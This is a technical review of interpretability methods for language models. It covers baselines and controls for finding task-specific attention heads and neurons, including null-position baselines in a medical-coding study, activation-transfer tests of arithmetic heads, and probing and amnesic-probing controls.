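For most models in the language study, the random control clearly shows that the number of units removed doesn't explain the harm. But a few indispensable units can make this control unstable. Suppose one position in the residual stream of a 36-layer model like Qwen2.5-3B held a value the model needed in every layer. A random 1% of units would include that position in at least one layer about 30% of the time, and at least one of three random sets would include it about 66% of the time. Something like this may explain why removing random units lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on false beliefs from 81.8% to 46.9%, while removing the selected units lowered it only to 77.1%. The 15 random sets that Jamaa and colleagues used give a more reliable average.

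Disabling the least-active units, those with t-values near zero, tests whether the response that the localiser measures is related to the harm. If this does less damage than disabling the selected units, responding differently to the two conditions is at least some guide to importance. But the least-active group can contain both units like D, which may be essential to all text, and units that are almost always silent. Too many units like D would hide real specialisation, while too many silent units would make any selection look important. Units with strongly negative t-values provide a different control, which tests whether responding more strongly to the target stimuli matters more than responding more strongly to the control stimuli. It did not on MATH.

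Neither control can show that the selected units are specific to one ability, since generic units can pass both. Testing other tasks addresses this directly. Jamaa and colleagues found this way that disabling the maths-selected units harmed theory of mind. Such tests can also provide evidence of specialisation. When Han and colleagues disabled neurons chosen for one social-reasoning task, accuracy fell by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in other domains. For formal reasoning the drops were 32.0% and 3.0%. Social reasoning showed some specialisation where the contrast localisers had found little, but the effect was the smallest of the four domains Han and colleagues studied.

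Even with other tasks as controls, related tasks might share only vocabulary, not a way of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of social and physical words but performs at chance on their reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If shared vocabulary alone had produced the divisions in the larger models, GPT-2 should have shown them too.

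## Using uneventful positions in the same text as the baseline

The baselines so far have come from other texts or other tasks. A maths problem differs from a Wikipedia article in subject, vocabulary, length and layout, and a component that responds to any of these differences can look specific to maths. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) instead took the baseline from the task's own text. It measures how much each attention head matters when a model chooses a diagnosis code for a hospital patient, then subtracts how much the same head matters at points in the same passage where the model isn't choosing a code.

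### Choosing a code one character at a time

The model is Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. Its prompt lists 5,651 codes from a standard classification of diseases, each with a short description, followed by a patient's discharge summary. The list takes up about 105,000 tokens. The prompt includes instructions to narrow the list to a plausible region and then choose among the codes in it. The model writes several thousand tokens of reasoning in prose, naming many codes, and then lists the ones it assigns.

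It writes a code such as N18.9, for chronic kidney disease, one character at a time. The first letter stands for a broad area of medicine, called a chapter, so a single token shows which area the model has chosen. Saha Roy measures this choice wherever the model first names a code in its reasoning:

margin = logit of the letter written − ln(sum of e^logit over the other letters)

This is the log-odds of that letter against all the others. The median was 6.02 nats, or odds of about 410 to 1. A head's importance is then

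I = margin − margin with the head's output replaced by its average

The replacement affects only the position from which the model predicts the letter, while the average covers every position in the prompt and the reasoning.

The study covers 2,064 such choices in 100 passages of reasoning. Human coders had assigned only 226 of the codes the model named, so the scores show which heads the model's choices depend on, but not what makes a choice correct.

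### Null positions and the corrected score

For the baseline, Saha Roy picked 20 random positions in the prose of each passage, all at least eight tokens from any code. The model isn't writing a code there, so a random letter takes the place of the letter written. The decision-specific score is

I_c = I − I_NULL

where I_NULL is the head's average importance at the null positions. The subtraction takes place within each passage, before averaging over passages.

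The baseline was far from zero. At null positions, 309 of the 1,600 heads consistently raised the random letter's margin and 282 consistently lowered it. The top 16 heads there had an average effect of 0.16 nats, compared with 0.26 nats for the top 16 at chapter choices.

Three invented heads show what the subtraction does.

| Head | I at chapter choices | I_NULL | I_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
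| B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.55 |

Head A matters more than head B when the model chooses a chapter, but A matters almost as much everywhere else, so B scores higher once the baseline is subtracted. A ratio would not work here, because B's baseline is zero and head C's is negative. Subtraction is also easier to justify here than it was for maths and prose, since both terms measure the margin between the same letters, in nats. However, subtracting C's negative baseline makes its score higher than its importance when the model chooses a chapter.

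Saha Roy compared one half of the null positions with the other and found no significant difference in any head. This shows that the statistics don't produce false discoveries. It doesn't show that the null positions are a good baseline for choosing a code, because two random halves of any set should agree.

### Most of the top heads were already late

Saha Roy compares the corrected and uncorrected rankings at the letter itself, so we can judge the correction's effect there. The ten most important heads keep their ranks after the subtraction. All ten are in layer 26 or later, so early heads would be absent from the top ten even without the correction.

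The measurement probably excludes much of the generic importance. Bair and colleagues switched off their universal heads at every position, which disrupts the processing of the whole text. Replacing a head's output only at the position before the letter preserves its output at earlier positions, where it may help join word fragments in the discharge summary. The margin is also unchanged by anything that affects all the letters equally, such as how likely the model is to write a letter at all.

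A mistake in the gradient estimates may also have contributed. Saha Roy used these estimates to choose which heads to test exactly, but they missed any effect that passes through later attention layers, which would include much of an early head's effect. A corrected run on half the passages kept 33 of the top 40 heads for chapter choices, so the mistake is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The correction makes more difference at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the 100 heads with the lowest corrected scores reduced the margin by 157%, almost as much as removing the 100 highest-scoring heads (160%) and far more than removing 100 random heads (9%). A reduction of more than 100% means that the model no longer prefers the letter it wrote. Saha Roy explains that large sets from the bottom include heads with strong generic effects. A low corrected score therefore doesn't show that the model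 can work without a head.

### Tracing the choice back into the prose

The margin is usually already large by the time the model writes the letter. To find where the choice first becomes detectable, Saha Roy cut the text off at earlier positions, added the words "So the code here is", and measured the margin for the letter the model went on to write. The locus is the earliest position from which this forced margin stays at 2 nats or more until the code.

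For 36% of choices, the locus was in the prose written since the previous code, a median of seven tokens before the letter. For another 29%, the forced answer was already clear at or before the previous code. For 32%, the added words never produced a clear answer. Saha Roy calls the chapter "elicitable" at the locus rather than decided, because a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given unforced.

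Gradient-based attribution then estimates how the forced margin would change if a head's output were replaced with its average at any one of the 64 tokens ending at the locus or any one of the added words. The head's importance in the prose is the sum of these estimates over the 64 prose tokens. Applying the same procedure to null positions, with a random letter, gives the totals used as I_NULL.

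None of the 40 highest-scoring heads is in layers 0–11. Layers 12–23 contain 31 of them, which account for 75% of the group's importance, and layers 24–31 contain the other nine. At the letter itself, two of the top 40 are in layers 12–23 and the other 38 are in layers 24–39. Nine heads are in both lists.

Saha Roy calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling the passages 1,000 times. The top prose head, L24H19, scores 0.265 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.244 to 0.288. It is followed by L22H16 at 0.249 (0.221 to 0.276), L24H1 at 0.228 (0.206 to 0.251) and L18H4 at 0.184 (0.111 to 0.251). The sixteenth head scores 0.106 (0.091 to 0.121). All 16 intervals exclude zero, but many overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. The intervals reflect only the variation between passages, not the error in the gradient estimates. In a check on ten choices from one passage, gradient estimates correlated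 at 0.84 with exact effects.

The result held up when the model wrote new reasoning from a shorter list of codes, and 31 of the top 40 prose heads were the same. The prose heads are somewhat deeper in QwQ-32B, a related model with 64 layers, even relative to its depth. The median layer of its top 40 was 41, compared with 21 in Qwen3-14B.

Saha Roy gives only corrected scores for the prose, so it is unclear whether early heads were unimportant to begin with or dropped out because of the subtraction. They may well have been more important here than at the letter, because the attribution covers 64 recent tokens instead of one, and much of what early heads do involves neighbouring tokens.

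### Where in the text the importance falls

The next table shows how the positive importance of all heads was distributed over the text before any subtraction. For null positions, the last token of the window replaces the locus.

| Position | Tokens | Choices with a locus in the prose | Null positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locus | 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 1–3 tokens earlier | 3 | 9% | 5% |
| 4–15 tokens earlier | 12 | 13% | 14% |
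| 16–63 tokens earlier | 48 | 21% | 31% |
| Added words | – | 48% | 47% |

About half of the importance falls on the prose and half on the added words, which are part of the test, not the model's final answer. The split is almost the same at null positions, so it isn't specific to choosing a code. At real choices, more of the importance is concentrated at the end of the prose. Per token, the locus has about 18 times as much importance as the most distant group, while the last token before a null position has about five times as much.

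Some of this concentration comes from how the windows were aligned. Saha Roy defined the locus by the rise in the forced margin, typically 8.3 nats within eight tokens, whereas null windows end at random places. Over half of the loci also fell on a word from a code description in the chosen chapter, although such words made up under 8% of the tokens examined. A head that responds to any informative medical word could therefore score above the baseline. Null windows ending on medical terms that don't lead to a code would be a better match.

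### The trouble with a random letter

The model scored the random letter below its competitors 99% of the time at null positions, but scored the written letter above its competitors 94% of the time at chapter choices. This difference matters for any head that widens the gaps between likely and unlikely letters, whatever the letters are.

Head C in the invented example is one of these. Suppose that removing it shrinks every gap by 5%. At a chapter choice where the letter written leads its only serious rival by 6 nats, the margin falls to 5.7, so I is 0.30. At a null position where the random letter trails by 5 nats, the margin rises to −4.75, so I_NULL is −0.25. C's score is then 0.30 − (−0.25) = 0.55, even though its effect is entirely generic.

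A head that flattens the preferences has the opposite effects and ranks too low. If such heads are common, importance at chapter choices and importance at null positions should be negatively correlated. The correlation across all heads is −0.24, although Saha Roy describes the two rankings as unrelated. The top ten heads still kept their ranks, so sharpening probably didn't determine which heads rank highest at the letter.

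Using the model's most probable letter at each null position, instead of a random one, would cancel the sharpening. But if the model were already tending to predict a code there, the baseline would contain some of the process it is supposed to exclude.

### Decisions that have already begun

How often this happens depends on how early a model's decision forms, which varies between tasks. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, found that the decision formed late in the reasoning. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a classifier predicting the final answer from the activations did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that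 answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before.

In the medical task, the model seems to have rarely chosen an answer before the reasoning starts. When Saha Roy added the forcing words straight after the prompt, the eventual letter had a clear margin in only 3% of cases. But the eight-token gap between null positions and codes is too short to exclude every choice in progress. When the locus was in the prose, it came at least 21 tokens before the letter in about a quarter of cases and at least 55 tokens before it in about a tenth, so a null position can easily fall between the locus and the code.

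With a random letter, such contamination would usually raise the scores of the heads responsible for the choice rather than hide them. If the model is leaning towards N and the random letter is K, a head that strengthens N by 0.2 nats lowers K's margin by up to 0.2, and subtracting the baseline adds this amount to the head's score. The effect is likely to be small, since even if one null position in ten were like this, the average would change by at most 0.02.

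### What the same text holds fixed

A null position has the same patient, medical vocabulary and style of reasoning as the choices in the same passage, and it follows the same 105,000-token list. If the baseline were short articles instead, a head that helps the model process very long prompts would look specific to medical coding. Null positions match the choices less exactly in where they fall in the text, because they are scattered at random through the reasoning.

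This baseline doesn't match the kind of token that comes next. The model is about to write a code at the decision position and ordinary prose at the baseline position, so a head that helps to write any code, or to pick any item from a list, gets a high score. "Decision-specific" is therefore a weaker description than "capability-specific".

Other choices in the same text make a stricter baseline. Saha Roy also scored the later characters of each code, and the character at which a code first differs from a similar one named earlier. L39H38 ranks first for all three kinds of choice. The null baseline correctly identifies this head as important for writing codes, but the head isn't specific to choosing a chapter. L30H11 ranks second for telling similar codes apart and 1,500th for choosing a chapter. Saha Roy estimated its importance for telling similar codes apart at 0.53 nats, then measured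 it exactly at 0.28, which still placed it third. Any two of the three top-40 lists share 24 to 26 heads, so most of the heads that pass the null test serve more than one kind of choice.

### Scrambled text as a baseline

Shuffling the words of a text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar and most of its meaning. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) compared a shuffled story with eight normal texts: two stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. The researchers moved a ten-word window along each text and used layer conductance to estimate how much each position contributed to predicting the next word. In all four models they tested, the last two words accounted for 30–40% of the importance in the early layers, and this share rose with depth.

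These profiles were almost the same for shuffled and normal text, with correlations above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles come from the model rather than the structure of the language. Much of what a layer-importance method measures may therefore be unrelated to the text's content, and removing that part requires a baseline.

The correlation is a lenient test, however. If the last word had 30% of the importance in one text and 90% in another, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine words, the two profiles would have a correlation of exactly 1. Rahimi and colleagues also averaged over many words at every position, which removes most of the influence of wording before the comparison. They scaled the scores to add up to 1 within each layer, so the results can't show whether shuffling makes a layer more or less important overall. Word type still made some difference,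 as recency mattered more for grammatical words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs.

Shuffled text would be a poor baseline for a capability because components that handle grammar and sentence meaning, such as AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units, have little to process in it. These components would then appear specific to any task written in sentences. Shuffling can also leave some of the task in the baseline, because a shuffled discharge summary still contains "kidney", which may be enough for the model to choose N.

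The table compares what each baseline can remove if the measure of importance works as intended.

| Baseline | Generic processing it removes | What can still look specific |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose from other texts | Joining word fragments, grammar, common vocabulary | The task's subject, style, layout and length |
| Null positions in the same text | The same, plus the subject's vocabulary and the handling of a long prompt | Writing codes and choosing from lists in general |
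| Other choices in the same text | The same, plus whatever all the choices share | Differences in difficulty or format between the choices |
| Shuffled text | Effects of position and of individual words | Grammar and sentence meaning |

An experimenter can combine these baselines, because a letter's margin can be measured at any position in any text. Each head could be scored against several baselines and assigned the lowest result, just as selectivity subtracts the largest damage to any other task. For medical coding, the most useful baseline to add would be choices from an unrelated list. Saha Roy also applied the procedure to legal documents and programming problems, but ranked the heads separately for each. Removing the medical heads during those tasks would show whether they are specific to medical coding or help the model choose labels of any kind.

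## Testing whether a selective head carries the computation

A head that beats every baseline matters more for one task than for others, but the baselines don't show what it contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two heads that matter most for GSM8K seem to fetch numbers, which both addition and subtraction require. Quirke looked for heads that determine which operation the model performs. The main test copies a head's activation from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for another, then checks whether the model switches operations. None of the heads tested this way passed.

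### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers often assign a role to a head because removing it hurts the model's performance, its activation contains the relevant information, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. Quirke treats these as separate findings and adds a fourth test, transfer to another prompt.

| Evidence | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switch the head off and measure the damage | What the head contributes |
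| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the task or operation from the head's activation | Whether the model uses that information |
| Same-prompt repair | Switch the head off, then restore its normal activation at some positions in the same prompt | Whether the activation would have the same effect in another prompt |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy the activation from a prompt with a different operation | Whether the operation caused the effect, or something else in the other prompt |

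For same-prompt repair, the score is the share of the damage that the restored activation undoes:

recovery = (damage from ablation − damage remaining after restoring) / damage from ablation

Restoring the head's activation at only some positions shows where the head matters, whereas restoring it at every position would undo the ablation. If restoring it at the positions of the question repairs the damage, the head contributes while the model processes the question. If the repair works only at the positions of the answer, the head helps to produce the answer.

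### Thirteen selective sets out of eighteen

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered five families of computation: arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties such as being odd or prime, the order of dates, and clock times. Questions about capital cities served as a factual control. Each family had 25 prompts with fixed templates.

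Quirke set each head's output to zero at every position, as in the head search by Bair and colleagues, and scored the head by how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. Quirke then ranked the heads by selectivity and combined the top five for each family. Of the 18 model-family pairs, 13 had a cleanly selective set, two had a set that also did broader damage, and three failed.

"Clean" covers a wide range of results. Removing the five arithmetic heads from Llama lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.166 nats, cutting its probability by about 15%. Removing Llama's date heads hurt another family 60% as much as it hurt dates, yet Quirke counts those heads as clean and counts Mistral's heads for number properties, at 44%, as broad.

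A selective effect on log-probability may also disappear when the model writes out its answers. L23H12, the top arithmetic head in Qwen, accounts for most of the effect of its set of heads. On a larger collection of 120 arithmetic prompts, removing it turned 9.2% of answers from right to wrong, but the worst-affected control family lost 10.0%, so by that measure the head isn't specific to arithmetic.

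### Clock times in Qwen

Qwen's heads for clock times had the highest selectivity of any set. Removing all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, leaving it about 15% as likely as before. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486 nats.

L0H0 is the leading head in the set. Restoring its activation in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%. A head that encodes the requested operation should behave like this, because the operation appears in the question.

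Quirke then copied L0H0's activations from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. For example, the source prompt might ask what time it is 3 hours after 7:00, and the target prompt what time it is 3 hours before 7:00. If L0H0 carries addition, copying its activations should make the model favour 10:00 over 4:00. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as likely. Without a control, this rise isn't enough to show that L0H0 carries addition.

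The same-computation control uses a source prompt that asks for the same operation as the target but differs in other ways. Copying activations from such a prompt can't switch the operation, yet it raised the source answer's score by 1.338 nats, slightly more than copying from an addition prompt did. The share of prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first also fell from 62.5% to 50.0%. In a further check, the scores of impossible and wrongly formatted answers moved together with those of the source answers. Quirke concludes that the activations carried broad information about the source prompt instead of a specific instruction to add.

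This is plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, so it receives only the vectors of individual tokens, before any layer has combined them. It can pass on the fact that "after" or "7" appeared earlier, but no layer has yet computed what is being asked. Copying its output throughout the prompt is a little like changing some of the words, as with early patches to the residual stream, so later layers receive a mixture of two questions.

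### Controlling for the answer and the size of the change

A same-computation control can't rule out that a head carries the answer itself. If copying the head's activation from "What is 7 + 2?" into "What is 7 − 2?" makes 9 more likely, the head may carry either "add" or "9". The same-answer control copies the activation from a prompt such as "What is 3 × 3?", which has the same answer but uses a different operation. If this makes 9 more likely by just as much, the effect doesn't depend on addition.

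Copying all five of Mistral's comparison heads from prompts with a different comparison reduced the share of right answers ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%. With the same-answer control, the share fell further, from 72.5% to 60.0%.

Two other controls check the procedure. A random change of the same size tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. Copying a prompt's own activations back into it should change nothing, and in these experiments it had almost no effect. The intervention counted as a transfer only if it had a larger effect than the controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

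The table shows the main heads that seemed to act while the model processed the question. The recovery figures come from restoring each head over the whole prompt or the second half of the prompt, whichever worked better. Values slightly above 1 mean the right answer became more likely than in the intact model.

| Model and family | Head | Recovery at prompt positions | Change in source answer (nats) | Prompts with a new top answer |
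|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | – |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | 0.9% |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | 0% |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | 0% |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | 0% |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | 4.6% |

Removing head L25H12 in Mistral worsened performance on questions about dates by 0.453 nats, and restoring it at prompt positions recovered all of that. But replacing its activation with one from a question that asked for the opposite order made no difference. The head may add much the same vector for both questions, so that copying it changes nothing. Mean ablation would help to test this. Alternatively, other heads may still have supplied the target question's own instruction and outweighed the copied one.

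L8H1 may have had no operation to transfer. A classifier using the activations of all five selected heads identified a prompt's family with 91.3% accuracy. But a classifier using L8H1 alone identified the type of comparison only 4.0% of the time, while guessing among the five types would be right about 20% of the time. Quirke still counts L8H1 as passing the decodability test.

### Why a failed transfer doesn't prove absence

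The full set of controls covers only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, although these include every model and every family. Most of the head-transfer results have no confidence intervals. Quirke tested only selected heads, singly or in small sets, so the operation could still be in MLP neurons or the residual stream, or spread over many heads.

The method might also fail to detect an operation that is present. To check this, Quirke used function vectors as a positive control, a case where the transfer should work. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced these vectors, which combine the outputs of a few heads that carry information about the task shown in a prompt's examples. In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the vector comes from pairs such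 as "hot: cold" and "fast: slow", and adding it to the prompt "good:" makes the model answer "bad".

In Qwen, a vector of this kind raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt contained an explicit instruction to make the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. So the method can supply a missing instruction, but this control doesn't show that it can override one. All the head-transfer tests required overriding an instruction, because each target prompt stated its own operation.

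Quirke found one case of overriding in a two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form at the position of its cue. Adding the right vector there raised the rate of switching from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the most effective random vector of the same size. The other two runs produced no strong state, so they offered no test of the method. This positive control used the residual stream of a tiny model, so the result may not apply to the heads of a large one.

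Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguished addition from subtraction inside expressions such as (a + b) × c. The two operations were easy to tell apart from the activations, but adding the direction to change addition to subtraction, or the reverse, produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way. This puts the true rate for each change below about 11% with 95% confidence. One of the two interventions had little effect of any kind, so its failure to produce the other answer is weaker evidence.

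In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) did transfer an operation in the same Qwen model. The experiment used the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. For a number such as 3, Shan recorded the residual stream in layers 20 and 21 when the prompt asked for the next number and when it asked for the previous one, then took the difference. Adding this difference when the prompt asked for the letter after i moved the model's answer from j towards h.

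The intervention closed 55% of the gap between the model's preferences on the two kinds of prompt, over all the numbers and letters and in both directions. Random changes of the same size closed about 3%. Differences taken from the wrong pair of operations closed 29%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed on both sets of data. Most of the others never reached the transfer test because the model didn't answer the ordinary questions reliably enough, so they are not evidence against transfer.

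Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, obtained much larger effects with MLP neurons in the later layers of Llama 3 models. They looked for calculations that a model solved in one format, such as Python code, but failed in another, such as a word problem. Copying the activations of neurons important in every format corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But the two prompts contained the same numbers and so had the same answer. The copied activations may simply have contained that answer, a possibility that Quirke's same-answer control tests.

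Transfer can also fail because a vector carries the format of its source prompt along with the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show this with a prompt for Llama 3.1 70B that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". An antonym vector taken from English examples made "sweet" much more likely. A vector taken from French examples instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one taken from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. Quirke's source and target prompts shared a template, so a difference in format probably doesn't explain those failures. Even the standard method can fail in other models for unclear reasons. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success using function vectors to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

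### Classifiers that learn what the model doesn't use

Decodability needs its own baseline, because a classifier can learn a pattern that the model never uses. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They trained classifiers to predict which of 45 part-of-speech labels each word had from the model's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always have label 17.

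The researchers made up these labels, so ELMo does not use them. A classifier can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The table shows the scores (%) of two kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |

The neural network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, because the same classifier learned random labels almost as well. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity", although it does not measure damage to other tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as a baseline for judging such classifiers.

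Comparing accuracy with the control task can also reverse a conclusion about layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but the difference from the control task was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The first layer's small lead may therefore come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

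Random labels are an imperfect baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of natural language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So the control score depends partly on how easily a classifier can identify words from the activations, as well as on its capacity to memorise.

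For Quirke's heads, other heads are the more useful baseline. Classifiers using the selected heads identified the prompt family with 76–93% accuracy, but classifiers using random heads from the same layers did as well or better. This isn't surprising, because each family has its own wording, and a classifier can tell "What time is it" from "Which number is the largest" without any information about a calculation. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar separation between the information heads contain and their effect on answers in Qwen2.5-7B, where none of the ten heads that represented a concept most consistently across formats were among the ten that most affected the answers.

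In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a classifier can detect in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with what the model uses there. They had the model judge factual statements true or false but instructed it to give wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a sum of features, most of which are inactive at any time. They ranked the features first by how closely they aligned with a truth classifier, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared near the top of both rankings.

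Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the classifier changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the classifier-only ones. The classifier's features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but how much the classifier relied on a feature was a poor guide to how much that feature affected the answer.

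### Deleting one direction leaves the information in place

A common way to test whether a model uses the information a linear classifier reads is to delete the direction the classifier relies on. Jiang shows that the information usually survives this deletion, so experimenters can't conclude that the model needed it if performance collapses, or that the model didn't need it if performance stays the same.

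Suppose, for example, that a model stores a value y twice, so that its activation is (y, y), and the classifier happens to read the first number. Setting that number to zero gives (0, y). The old classifier fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without any loss. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model reads the first number, even though y is still available, but stays the same if the rest reads the second, even though it depends on y.

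Jiang checked for surviving information by training a new classifier after each deletion. In the small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a new classifier could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The drop shows that later layers were sensitive to that direction, but it doesn't show how the model would have performed without any information about depth.

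A better test is to delete a direction, train a new classifier, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this procedure to the final layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They compared the effect on word prediction with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

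| Property removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A classifier could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. The task was also easy, because the model could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

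Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but that result is hard to interpret because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger, since random deletion left accuracy 44 points higher than deleting part-of-speech information did. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two newer ways of removing a property, which give better results in such tests than repeated deletion.

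Jiang found that information can seem unimportant after a single deletion but turn out to matter after repeated deletion. One test used Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. Deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points at the most sensitive layer, but the results varied so much between training runs that the effect may be zero. Deleting up to 256 directions gave a chance-corrected drop of 0.71, compared with 0.02 for random directions.

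Single deletions are also misleading about where in the network a variable matters. On the bracket task, a classifier read nesting depth most accurately from layer 11 of Pythia-160M, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. An experimenter who deleted it only at the layer with the most accurate classifier would have missed the largest effect.

Repeated deletion is often incomplete in larger models. In Jiang's tests on pretrained models, classifier accuracy fell to the level of guessing in only four of 16 runs before the limit of 256 directions. Even a complete deletion removes only what a linear classifier can detect. In one training run of Mamba, a sequence model without attention, after deletion of 23 directions a new classifier scored 51.4% on the odd-or-even task, compared with 50% for guessing. The model still solved the task as well as before, perhaps because it also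 stored the answer in a form no linear classifier could detect.
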